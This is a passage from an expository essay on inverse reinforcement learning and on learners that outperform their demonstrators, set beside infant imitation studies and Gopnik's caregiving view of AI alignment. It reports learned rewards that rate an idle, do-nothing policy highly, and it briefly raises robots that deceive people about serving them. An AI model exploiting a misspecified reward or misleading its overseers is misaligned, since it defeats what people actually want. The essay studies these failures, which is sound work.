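Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate this with a poker player whose hand only one other hand could beat. Her opponent bets as if he holds that hand, and she calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to him, believe he has the better hand and want him to win. Her call fits either goal, and an observer couldn't tell which she has just by being better at poker. It would help to see what she does when she knows his cards, or to find out whether she based her decision on the cards or on his manner. An observer who plays poker badly could do both, but would still have to assume that a player who calls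 when she knows she will win wants the money.

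## Learners that have outperformed their demonstrators

A learner that starts out worse than the expert can end up better. Researchers have built several such learners since 2007, mostly for driving simulators, video games and simulated robots, where they can check the result against a score that the learner never sees. Each learner had some information about the goal, such as a ranking of the demonstrations, but no list of the expert's mistakes. Several failed when that information was misleading.

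### Knowing which features are good

Abbeel and Ng's learner matches the expert's feature totals, so it can't do much better or much worse than the expert. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by telling the learner whether each feature is good or bad. They tell it that speed is good and collisions are bad, but not how much speed would make up for a collision.

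They treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy ψ, which can be a random mixture of several policies. An opponent then chooses the weights *w* that make the learner look worst in comparison with the expert:

$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\;\min_{w}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big]\qquad\text{with } w_i\ge 0,\;\; \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here μ(ψ) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the learner and the expert, with every feature written so that more of it is better. The value *v*\* is the improvement over the expert that the learner can guarantee whatever the true weights are. It is never negative, because the learner can always match the expert.

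The learner's guaranteed gain over the expert is positive when some policy provides more of every feature than the expert does. Suppose a driver scores 5 for speed and 4 for safety, while policy A would score 9 and 5, and policy B 6 and 8. An opponent who sets the weights can limit the learner's gain to 1 by putting all the weight on safety if the learner chooses A, or on speed if it chooses B. But if the learner tosses a coin between them, it averages 7.5 for speed and 6.5 for safety, which is 2.5 more than the driver on both, so no choice of weights can reduce its gain.

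A learner that doesn't know a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. Any gain on one is then an equal loss on the other, so the opponent puts the weight on the loss and *v*\* drops to zero. The guaranteed improvement therefore comes entirely from knowing the signs.

To find the mixture, the learner starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then moves weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert, and repeats. It solves a planning problem in every round, as Abbeel and Ng's learner does, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

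Syed and Schapire tested their method and Abbeel and Ng's on a simulated three-lane motorway. One expert drove at top speed, ignored collisions and hit other cars 1.1 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced this exactly, while Syed and Schapire's kept the speed but reduced collisions to 0.5 a second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, hitting cars 2.23 times a second and leaving the road 8 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method matched both figures, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

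The new learner drove just as well with no expert to watch, so the bad expert's demonstrations apparently contributed nothing. The result is also an improvement only by the researchers' standards. This expert hit cars on purpose, so a learner trying to find out what he wanted should have concluded that he wanted to hit them.

### Ranking the demonstrations

Instead of the signs of the features, a learner can have a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that infers a reward from such a ranking. A neural network assigns a reward *r* to each state, and training adjusts it until higher-ranked demonstrations have higher totals. The network's probability that demonstration *j* is better than demonstration *i* is

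$$P(j \text{ better than } i)=\frac{e^{\sum_{s\in j} r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in i} r(s)}+e^{\sum_{s\in j} r(s)}}$$

This applies the same Boltzmann formula to whole recordings instead of single actions. Fitting it requires no planning, so the learner can infer the reward before learning to play the game. It then practises, using the inferred reward as its score.

T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some attempts are better than others, rather than one that makes the expert's behaviour nearly optimal. For example, suppose a robot runs 1, 2 and 3 metres in three attempts, and someone ranks the longest run highest. A reward for distance explains the ranking, and it would rate a 10-metre run higher still, although no one has demonstrated one.

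On simulated robots and Atari games, T-REX's learner often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) compared T-REX with a successor, Bayesian REX, which keeps a large sample of possible rewards instead of a single one. Both methods used the same 12 ranked demonstrations of each game. The last column shows generative adversarial imitation, which cannot use rankings, so it learned from ten demonstrations about as good as the best of the 12.

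| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 370 |

T-REX scored between 1.2 and 7 times as much as the best demonstration. The ranking contained very little information. There are about 479 million ways to order 12 demonstrations, so specifying one order takes only 29 bits, less than four characters of text. However, the researchers ranked the demonstrations by the game's score, which a person judging by eye could only approximate. T-REX still worked well when they introduced many errors into the ranking.

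Whoever does the ranking need not be good at the game. Someone who has never played Breakout can see which player broke more bricks.

### How the rankings misled the learner

In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the better demonstrations also lasted longer, so a reward for staying alive could explain much of the ranking. Brown and colleagues tested this with a policy that never did anything. It survived for almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator timed out. Its true score was zero, but its predicted total, averaged over the sampled rewards, was 102.5. A partly trained policy with a true score of 2,587 had a predicted total of 57.6.

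The idle policy's predicted total varied widely across the sampled rewards. At the 5th percentile it was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the other policy, so a cautious learner that judged policies by the 5th percentile would have rejected the idle policy.

In Breakout, the same caution would have led to the wrong choice. A policy that never released the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0, while one that scored 401 had a 5th percentile of −370. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the demonstrations gave no evidence that breaking the upper rows of bricks was good. After the researchers added one recording of each policy to the ranking, with the good one at the top and the idle one at the bottom, the 5th percentiles changed to 289 for the good policy and −13.5 for the idle one. The learner had found a far better way to play, but a person had to look at the result and confirm that it was better.

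In a harder test, Bayesian REX inferred rewards for two recordings of Beam Rider. In one, someone played badly. In the other, someone only pretended to play, moving and firing while trying not to hit anything. The inferred rewards ranked the bad player higher, as the true scores did.

### Making a ranking out of noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for a person to rank the demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, trains a copy of the expert by imitation, then records the copy with increasing amounts of random behaviour added. It assumes that more randomness makes the results worse, ranks the recordings accordingly, and gives them to T-REX. For example, if random steering puts a car on the verge more often, the learner infers that the verge is bad, but it can ignore the colour of the sky, which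 is the same at every level of randomness.

On simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX could significantly outperform the expert. Brown and colleagues believed it was the first imitation method to do so without extra information such as true rewards or human preferences. They also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the expert:

$$J^*-J_E \;>\; \varepsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}$$

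J\* is the highest total reward anyone could earn, and J_E is what the expert earns. ε_R is the largest error in the inferred reward of any state, and ε is the largest difference between the feature totals of the learner's final policy and those of the best policy. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the inferred reward of each state is accurate to within 0.01, and the feature totals differ by at most 3. The right-hand side is 3 + 2 = 5, so the learner will beat any expert who falls more than 5 short of the best possible total reward. The condition does not depend on the learner's initial skill.

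Outperforming the demonstrator does require an accurate reward, and ranking recordings by how much noise was added can misjudge some mistakes. Alice, who leaves her paper until the last day, would do slightly better to write it early. A randomised copy of her will sometimes start early, but D-REX ranks the randomised recordings below the original, so those early starts count as evidence against working early. D-REX therefore suits a clumsy expert better than one with bad habits. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises the more general objection that performance in complex tasks may not fall steadily as noise increases.

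### Watching an expert improve

A beginner's later attempts are usually better than the earlier ones, so their order gives a rough ranking. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine a Frenchman who watches his Japanese friend learn a board game by playing against her grandfather. He speaks no Japanese, so nobody can explain the rules to him. The researchers ask whether he could work out the aim of the game from the way her play changes, and then beat both players.

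They assume that she improves in a particular way. At each stage she estimates how good each action would be if she went on playing as she does now, and then shifts towards the better actions according to the Boltzmann formula. If her policy changes from π₁ to π₂, the learner can work backwards to a reward:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)+\lambda\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s')\big)$$

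As in Cao and colleagues' formula, λ is the size of her bonus for keeping her choices varied. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much her policy changed in the state *s*′. The first term reflects everything an action leads to, and the second removes the later consequences, leaving only the immediate reward. The recovered reward is exact except for potential shaping, which doesn't change the best policy in the same environment. The learner can therefore work out the best policy from two successive policies, even if both are poor.

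Jacq and colleagues confirmed this in a small grid. The expert's initial random policy scored −19.7, and its first improved policy scored 0.72. A learner trained on the reward inferred from those two policies scored 5.68, the highest possible score.

In that test the learner knew both policies exactly. When it had to estimate them from 1,000 recorded actions at each stage, it outperformed experts that used three different learning methods. It did slightly worse than experts that used a fourth method, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

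They then tested four simulated robots, scoring the learner on a scale where 0 is the expert's score when observation began and 1 is its score when observation ended. The learner scored 1.54 with a reaching arm, 1.40 with a running robot and 1.53 with a four-legged ant. With a one-legged hopping robot it scored −0.99, far below the expert's starting score. That robot often falls over early in training, and the researchers suspect that the learner inferred that lying on the ground was a goal. The researchers stopped the experts before they had finished learning and gave the learner two million steps of practice, so in its three successes it outperformed experts that were only partly trained.

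Real beginners often get worse before they get better, so Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), assume only that the expert keeps adjusting its policy in the direction that increases its expected reward fastest. The direction of these adjustments gives information about the reward, even if the expert never reaches the best policy and sometimes makes too large a change and does worse.

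Suppose the list of numbers θ defines the expert's policy, and the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights *w*. The expected change from one stage to the next is then

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta\mu(\theta_t)\,w$$

where η is the size of the step and ∇μ records how each feature total responds to a small change in each number. The learner chooses the weights that best fit all the observed changes. If it knows the policies and has *n* recordings at each stage, its error in the weights shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*. Watching more stages also helps, although in theory only more recordings per stage can remove the error completely.

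Ramponi and colleagues compared three methods on the reaching arm and the hopping robot. Their own method found a good reward for both, though the learner then trained more slowly on the arm. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the hopper again. T-REX, which ranked the attempts by their order, succeeded on the hopper but failed on the arm. Ramponi and colleagues' method had an easier task, because the researchers gave it a short list of relevant features, such as how far the hopper had moved, while the other two had to learn a reward with neural networks.

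A beginner's choices can even reveal more about her preferences than an experienced person's. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows this with a simple example. One action usually produces an apple and another a banana, but the outcomes are sometimes swapped. If they are swapped half the time, the two actions are equivalent, so an experienced person's choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. A beginner who likes apples, however, will tend to repeat an action that has just produced an apple and switch after getting a banana.

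In a larger test with 25 possible rewards, beginners revealed more about their reward than settled experts when both chose carelessly, but less when both chose carefully. The beginner's mistakes were useful only if the learner knew that she was still learning. When it treated her as a settled expert, it identified the right reward barely more often than the 4 per cent expected from guessing.

### Guarantees for an expert who is still learning

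A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before she finds out that she likes thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, ask what a learner can infer about her in the meantime (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026). They consider two assumptions about how she learns.

Under the weaker assumption, the demonstrator has *no regret*, meaning that the total reward she loses by not making the best choice from the start grows more slowly than the number of choices *T*, so her average loss shrinks to zero. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and she loses at most *f*(*T*) in total, a learner that always predicts that her last choice was the best one loses at most 1 + *f*(*T*). If her situation varies, the learner can remember her last choice in each state, and it then loses at most the number of states plus *f*(*T*).

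This learner only copies her one step behind, so it is guaranteed to do almost as well as she does, but not to learn the rest of her reward function. If she watches a thriller every night, she may like all genres equally or detest everything except thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a case like this to prove that, for any method, there is a no-regret expert for whom the total error in the predicted rewards grows in proportion to *T*.

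The stronger assumption is that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of the rewards, and that the total error in those estimates up to time *T* is at most *f*(*T*), which again grows more slowly than *T*. The learner counts how often she has chosen each option and inverts the formula. Once she has tried everything at least once, the learner's total error in the rewards is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

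$$\sum_t \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left[\frac{2}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big(2|A|(T-1)/\delta\big)}{t-1}}+\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}\right]$$

Here |A| is the number of options, α is her reliability and κ is the probability of her least likely option. The square-root term comes from the limited number of choices the learner has seen, and the other term comes from what she still had to learn. If *f* grows like √*t* and κ does not shrink, the total grows only slightly faster than √*T*, so the average error goes to zero. This learner can eventually outperform her, because it can pick the best option every time while she keeps making mistakes.

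The learner has to know α and can determine the rewards only up to an added constant. The factor 1/κ is a more serious limitation. If she chooses some genre once in a thousand evenings, this factor multiplies the bound by 1,000, so the guarantee is weakest for things people rarely do.

### Beating a teacher without inferring a reward

Some learners have outperformed their demonstrators without inferring a reward. Zhang and colleagues, in *Transcendence* (2024), trained a neural network to predict moves in online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When it always played the move it predicted as most likely, it reached a rating of about 1,500. Choosing the most likely move helps because it works like a majority vote among players. If 11 players each have an independent 60 per cent chance of finding the right move, a majority of them will find it 75 per cent of the time.

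The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. A network trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the games. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), by several of the same researchers, adds two other ways to outperform a group of experts. A learner can rely on whichever expert is best at each kind of question, or it can combine what different experts know.

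In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on answers from much weaker ones, and the strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. A model of GPT-4's size, supervised by one about as capable as GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when the training method reinforced its own confident answers. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, closing only about a tenth of the gap between its supervisor's performance and what it could have achieved with correct labels.

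Charikar and colleagues (2024) later proved, for a simplified version of the problem, that the strong model improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A strong model that could reproduce all its supervisor's errors would gain nothing. These results are also poor evidence against the claim that the learner must be smarter, because the strong model was more capable from the start. The chess network and the Atari learners are better evidence, since they started with no skill at their games.

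### Whether values come with such information

These learners needed a sign, a ranking, a trend or an assumption about noise, but they did not need to start out better than the expert. Some of this information is available for human values.

People agree about many of the signs, such as that pain is bad and health is good. A learner that knew the signs could safely recommend a bus route that is both quicker and cheaper. But if every quicker route costs more, Syed and Schapire's guaranteed improvement is zero, and the learner does what people already do. Most difficult decisions involve trade-offs like this. Even an obvious sign can be wrong for a particular person. Saving time is usually good, but not for a man spending Sunday with his father.

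Rankings are easier to get, because people can often judge what they cannot do. Someone who can't cook can still rank three soups. If the soups contain 1, 2 and 3 grams of salt and she ranks the saltier ones higher, a reward for salt explains her ranking, and a learner that optimised it might serve her a soup with 30 grams. She would notice that mistake when she tasted the soup, but a similar mistake about how to bring up children might go uncorrected for decades.

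A trend is harder to interpret when the goal is unknown. A woman who sees fewer friends every year may be discovering that she likes solitude, or she may be becoming lonely. A learner that assumes her choices are improving will conclude that she wants to be alone. We can tell from a chess player's rating that she is getting better, but to tell whether someone's life is getting better, we already need some idea of what is good for her.

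In all the IRL experiments, the researchers also had a true score that showed when the learner had gone wrong. In Beam Rider, the learner rated the idle policy above every policy that really played. Nobody has such a score for human values, so people would have to judge the results themselves, including results they could not have produced. The researchers corrected the Breakout learner with just two extra comparisons, but they already knew what a good game of Breakout looks like.

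## How people learn from those who know more

Researchers could check the Atari learners against the game's score, but children have no such score. They start out worse than the adults around them at almost everything, yet they learn to talk, cook and tie their shoes. Similarly, an apprentice who can't make a chair learns from a master who can. Defenders of IRL infer from these examples that a learner need not be smarter than the expert.

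People learn from one another in several ways, and only some of them involve working out what the expert wants. A girl who copies her father's way of tying a knot may not know what the knot is for. She has learned from someone who knows more without inferring a reward function.

### Reading goals from movement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether adults infer goals roughly as Bayesian IRL does. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, and told them the dot was an alien heading for one of three places, A, B or C. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the dot's way. When the wall was solid, a dot that went round it could equally well have been heading for A or B. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B and the dot still went round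 it, participants thought B much less likely.

The researchers compared these ratings with a model in which the dot chooses its moves by the Boltzmann formula and the observer applies Bayes' theorem. When the dot's goal was fixed in the model, the predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the goal could change, the correlation was 0.97.

The two versions also needed different assumptions about how careless the dot was. For the fixed-goal version to explain detours, a move that wasted one step had to be 61 per cent as likely as the best move. The version with changeable goals fitted best when that figure was only 14 per cent. People apparently thought the dot moved fairly competently and sometimes changed its goal, rather than moving clumsily towards a single goal.

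A much simpler rule, which assumes the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards, did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96. It failed mainly when the last move fitted both A and B. In those cases, people remembered that the dot had not used the gap, and rated A nearly twice as likely as B. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the dot had at an earlier point. The changeable-goal model correlated with their answers at 0.95, the simple rule at 0.91 and the fixed-goal model at only 0.57.

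These results are good evidence that people do something like IRL. They don't show whether a weaker observer can understand a stronger agent, because any adult can solve such a maze as easily as the dot can.

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, studied observers who could not do what they were watching. Their 80 infants were too young to jump or climb. In the first experiment, 24 of them watched a cartoon circle that jumped over a low barrier to reach a square but turned back from a medium one. To reach a triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a tall one. If the circle acts only when the reward is greater than the effort, then

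$$C_{\text{low}}<R_{\text{square}}<C_{\text{medium}}<R_{\text{triangle}}<C_{\text{tall}}$$

where C is the cost of a jump and R is the reward for reaching a shape. The circle must therefore value the triangle more. The infants next saw the circle standing between the two shapes on level ground. They looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it went to the square and 21.8 seconds when it went to the triangle. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected it to choose the triangle.

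The infants might have been responding to the height or length of the jump rather than the effort, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ramps of different steepness, and then with gaps of different widths. The infants again looked longer when the circle chose the shape it had worked less hard to reach. Over the three experiments, they looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when it made that choice and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other shape.

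The medium barrier is like the voucher for the man at the café, because in both cases a known sacrifice puts a limit on an unknown reward. The infants only had to know that a higher jump takes more effort, which is much easier than knowing how to jump. This counts against the planning claim, at least where an observer can see the effort.

An observer often can't tell how much effort an action takes. A novice who watches a surgeon may not know which cut was routine and which needed all her concentration, and would then misjudge what she was willing to do for the patient. Liu and colleagues point out that they tested only physical effort, and that nobody knows whether infants treat mental effort or risk in the same way.

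Some of the other evidence about infants is weaker than it once looked. An influential study suggested that when two objects swap places, 11-month-olds expect a hand to keep reaching for the same object. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) reports that when several laboratories tried to repeat the study, the infants anticipated the hand's path and not its goal. This result does not directly contradict the barrier experiments, because the laboratories measured where infants looked before the hand arrived, whereas Liu and colleagues measured how long they looked afterwards. But it is a reason to be careful in claiming how much infants understand.

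### Finishing what an adult failed to do

An observer who can tell what someone was trying to do can sometimes do it better. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, gave 40 children aged 18 months five toys they had never seen. One was a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull, and another was a string of beads that fitted into a cylinder. Some children saw an adult do the intended action three times. Others saw him try and fail three times, when his hand slipped off the dumbbell or the beads landed on the table. He never said what he was trying to do or looked disappointed. With ten children in each group and five toys, each group had 50 chances to complete an action.

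| What the children saw | Intended actions they completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 38 |
| The adult trying and failing | 40 |
| The adult handling the toys without trying | 10 |
| No demonstration | 12 |

Children who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen successes. They took only about five seconds on average to produce the action after touching the toy, which left no time for long trial and error. They did better than their demonstrator, though no one had told them that his slips were mistakes.

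In a second experiment, 60 children saw either a person or a mechanical device lose grip of the dumbbell. The device had pincers that pulled and slipped much as fingers do. Afterwards, 60 per cent of the children in the person group pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent in the device group.

Children who knew the goal still needed the skill to achieve it. One toy was a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a peg. About half the children failed to fit it, even after seeing the adult succeed, and Meltzoff put this down to their limited dexterity.

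Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, proposed that the children might have learned about the toys rather than the adult's intention. A child who sees beads dangling at the rim of a cylinder can work out what to do with them, whoever is holding them. To test this, the researchers hid the adult's actions behind a screen, so children saw each toy only before and after the actions. In another condition, the adult only brought the relevant parts close together. Over 20 seconds, children in both conditions completed as many of the intended actions as children who had watched failed attempts. When the researchers counted only each child's first action, those who had watched a success did best.

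This explanation does not easily account for the results with Meltzoff's device, because its pincers made almost the same movements with the dumbbell. The children watched the device as closely as they watched the person, though they may have been looking at the strange machine more than at the toy. Huang and colleagues also report that when two other researchers repeated the failed-attempt test, it worked with 18-month-olds but rarely with 12-month-olds. Seeing only the finished result did not help either age group as much, although those children had not seen how the toy looked at the start.

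Either way, a less capable learner did better than the demonstration. But if Huang and colleagues are right, the children learned what a toy was for, which is useful but much less than learning what a person wants.

### Copying without understanding

In Meltzoff's experiment, one adult handled the toys aimlessly, for example by sliding a loop along the top of a screen. Nine of the ten children who saw this copied at least one of his movements. According to Meltzoff and Williamson (2010), infants pick up the tools and mental strategies of their culture's experts by copying in this way. A child who copies an expert benefits from whatever the expert knows, including reasons the child could not follow.

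Psychologists disagree about how much thought goes into imitation. In an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 14-month-olds watched a woman turn on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69 per cent of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was clutching a blanket, only 21 per cent did, and the rest used their hands. The researchers concluded that infants consider whether the method made sense in the circumstances. The blanket explained why the woman used her forehead, but if her hands were free, she must have had some other reason. If so, the infants were reasoning like the humble chess learner, who assumes that a strong player who makes a puzzling move has seen something the learner missed.

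Miriam Beisert and colleagues suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants, so they gave infants five minutes to get used to it before the demonstration. SciTechDaily reports that the share who used their heads rose to around 70 per cent, even though the woman's hands were still occupied. Moritz Daum, one of the researchers, argued that if the infants were thinking rationally, a longer look at the blanket should, if anything, have made them copy her less.

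*Rationality or Resonance* (Sperotto, 2012) summarises a different explanation, in which seeing an action activates the infant's own plans for similar movements. An infant who leans over to touch a lamp with its head has to rest its hands on the table, so the woman's posture is easier to match when her hands are free and she does the same. However, 12-month-olds tested with a different task also copied an unusual action more often when the adult had chosen it freely. It seems fairly certain that infants copy some actions and not others, but much less certain that they do so by judging the expert's reasons.

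Older children copy actions they can see are useless, a habit psychologists call *over-imitation*. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed it in 2005 with a puzzle box that held a reward. The demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then used it to get the reward out through an opening in the front. When the box was opaque, young chimpanzees and children aged three and four copied both steps. When it was transparent, showing that the top hole led nowhere, the chimpanzees tended to skip the useless step, but the children still copied it.

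In 2007, Derek Lyons and colleagues tried to stop children from copying an adult's unnecessary actions. They first praised the children for spotting such actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before opening it, and later told them to leave out anything silly. The children still copied useless steps. Lyons and colleagues suggested that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as part of how it works.

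Other psychologists think children copy to get on with people. Powell and Spelke (2017) cite a finding that five-year-olds expect someone to like a person she has copied more than a person she chose not to copy. If children see copying as a friendly gesture, they have a reason to copy a step even when they know it does nothing.

Over-imitation can be sensible for a learner who knows much less than the expert. Suppose a puzzling step in a recipe takes one minute, and leaving it out has a 5 per cent chance of ruining an hour's work. Skipping the step would save one minute but waste three on average, so it is better to do it. Some traditional ways of preparing bitter cassava remove cyanide from the root. A cook who has never heard of cyanide is safe if she follows every step, but she would risk poisoning if she dropped the steps she could not explain.

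People can even improve on what they were given without understanding it. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked participants to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person had five attempts, then passed the settings and speeds of the last two to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster from one person to the next, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In another version, participants could also pass on a written theory. Many theories were incomplete, and the people who inherited them tended to explore only the settings those theories covered.

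This is strong evidence that a chain of learners can surpass its first expert without anyone knowing where that expert went wrong. But like the Atari researchers, the participants had a score, because they could test on the track which wheel was faster.

### Learning from a machine that plays better

People can also learn from an expert whose abilities no human has. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues published a study in which chess grandmasters learned from the program AlphaZero. The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that affected its choice of moves. They kept only those that another program could learn from examples and that human games did not already contain. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, saw the moves AlphaZero would play, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than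 on the first ones.

Four grandmasters are too few to establish how much such lessons help, and practice may account for some of the gain. Still, they learned something from a stronger player. They already knew that AlphaZero's goal was to win, so they were learning a skill rather than a goal. The researchers also made the lessons easier by removing ideas that looked too hard to teach.

In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a team at Carnegie Mellon University had people infer a goal from a machine's behaviour. Participants watched a simulated robot deliver packages on a small grid and then predicted its route in new situations. The robot earned 26 points for a delivery and lost 1 for each move and 3 for entering mud. Participants knew that deliveries, moves and mud mattered, but not how much each one did.

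If the robot makes two extra moves to avoid a patch of mud, the penalty for crossing the mud must be at least that of two moves. If it then walks through mud because the way round would take four extra moves, the penalty is at most that of four moves. The researchers picked demonstrations that narrowed the possible rewards in this way. They also predicted that a test question would be harder if only a narrow range of rewards could explain the robot's route, because people would need to know the reward well to predict that route. People's scores and confidence fell as the predicted difficulty rose. Participants did better on hard questions when the demonstrations had little clutter and changed one thing at a time. Arranging the demonstrations from easy to hard had no strong effect.

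People could infer a good deal about the robot's reward even though the robot planned perfectly. But the grid was small enough for people to plan well on it too, and the demonstrations were chosen to be informative, whereas most experts don't choose their actions to inform an observer.

### What people already share with those they watch

In nearly all of these experiments, the learner resembled the expert. An 18-month-old has dropped things and lost her grip many times, so she knows what a slip looks like. Meltzoff calls this a "Like-Me" view of other people. He and Williamson think imitation helps build it by showing infants how they are similar to others and different from them.

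This likeness provides the error model that IRL lacks. Nobody who sees the man walk to a café and find it closed supposes that he wanted a walk, because everyone has made a similar mistake. A friend who has put off her own work understands Alice's nine days of delay without any theory of hyperbolic discounting. People also share hunger, pain and embarrassment, so they can rule out most of the strange goals that would fit someone's behaviour equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong argued that a learner has to get such assumptions from somewhere other than behaviour. People have them from the start or acquire them by living a human life.

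In the experiment with the mechanical pincers, most children inferred what a person had meant to do when the person's hand slipped, but few did anything about it when pincers slipped in almost the same way. A machine watching people may have the reverse problem, seeing only an arm movement where a toddler would see a failure. If so, it would need to learn about human error from another source. Text is one, but people mostly write about mistakes they find surprising or important, and have little reason to explain that someone who drops a cup did so by accident.

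Human learning is therefore a counterexample to the claim that the learner must be smarter than the expert. The toddlers in these experiments are not more competent than adults at anything. They can learn from adults because they are similar to them, so their success doesn't show that a machine without that similarity could do the same. The objection could be restated to say that the learner must either resemble the expert or know how they differ.

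A drawback of resembling the expert is that an observer may share the expert's biases and not notice them. If two colleagues both underestimate how long a job will take, each will find the other's schedule reasonable, and neither can correct the other. Similarity is therefore more useful for understanding what someone is trying to do than for finding mistakes that everybody makes. A machine without our habits might see those mistakes more easily, once it knew what we wanted.

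### Knowing what someone wants and wanting it too

A child can learn what her parents want without wanting it herself. Meltzoff notes that children understand that other people's desires can differ from their own before they understand that other people's beliefs can. In 1997, Betty Repacholi and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik tested children's understanding of desires with crackers, which most small children like, and raw broccoli, which most do not. An adult tasted both and acted delighted by the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers. When she held out her hand for more food, 14-month-olds usually gave her crackers, but 18-month-olds tended to give her broccoli.

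The older children had worked out what she liked, although they still preferred crackers. Inferring a goal is different from adopting it. A confidence trickster also has to know what his victim wants, but he uses that knowledge against the victim. Experiments on goal reading are evidence only about inferring goals.

Tomasello et al. (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, observe that some apes and monkeys understand more about others' intentions than researchers used to think, yet don't take part in a culture as human children do. They conclude that understanding intentions is not enough to explain human culture.

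Copying is better at passing on what people do than what they value. A boy who grows up in a religious family may learn to say grace before every meal, and may later say it at his own table because a meal feels wrong without it. He has picked up a skill and a norm, but watching him say grace won't show whether he has also picked up his parents' faith. Similarly, an apprentice can learn to make perfect chairs from a master who loves the work, but make them only for the money. A learner that reproduces an expert's behaviour has therefore not necessarily acquired the value behind it.

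Designers of a machine can in principle close this gap. The learner in Russell's proposal has no objective except the human's reward, so once it has inferred that a woman likes broccoli, it has a reason to fetch her some. Like the 18-month-olds, it should help her get the broccoli without wanting to eat it. The comparison with children therefore makes this part of the problem look harder than it is for IRL, provided that engineers can build a system that pursues the reward it has inferred.

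### Gopnik's case for caregiving

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, a column for other psychologists, Gopnik argues that raising children is a better model for aligning machines than the usual approach of having them infer people's goals and help achieve them. People are often poor judges of their own goals, and their goals conflict. She would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, but she scrolls, so a computer that watched her could easily misjudge what she wants. A truly intelligent system would also have to revise its goals when the world changed. She asks whether anyone wants robots that suppress their own goals and persuade us that they are doing what we want.

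Gopnik's answer is that people have always had to raise intelligent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Parents, grandparents and teachers pass on what earlier generations have learned. They also keep children safe as they explore, so that each generation can develop new values for new circumstances. In her view, caregivers extend their own interests to include the child's, as a father does for a baby who promises him nothing. She contrasts this with a contract, in which each side gives something up in return for a benefit. If machines ever become truly autonomous, she writes, people will have to care for them and help them form their own goals.

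Her first reason is a strong version of the error claim. Her proposal also describes human learning better than the goal-reading experiments do. A child learns her values through more than silent observation. People answer her questions, stop her when she hits her brother, and explain why it was wrong. They also let her try things and see what happens.

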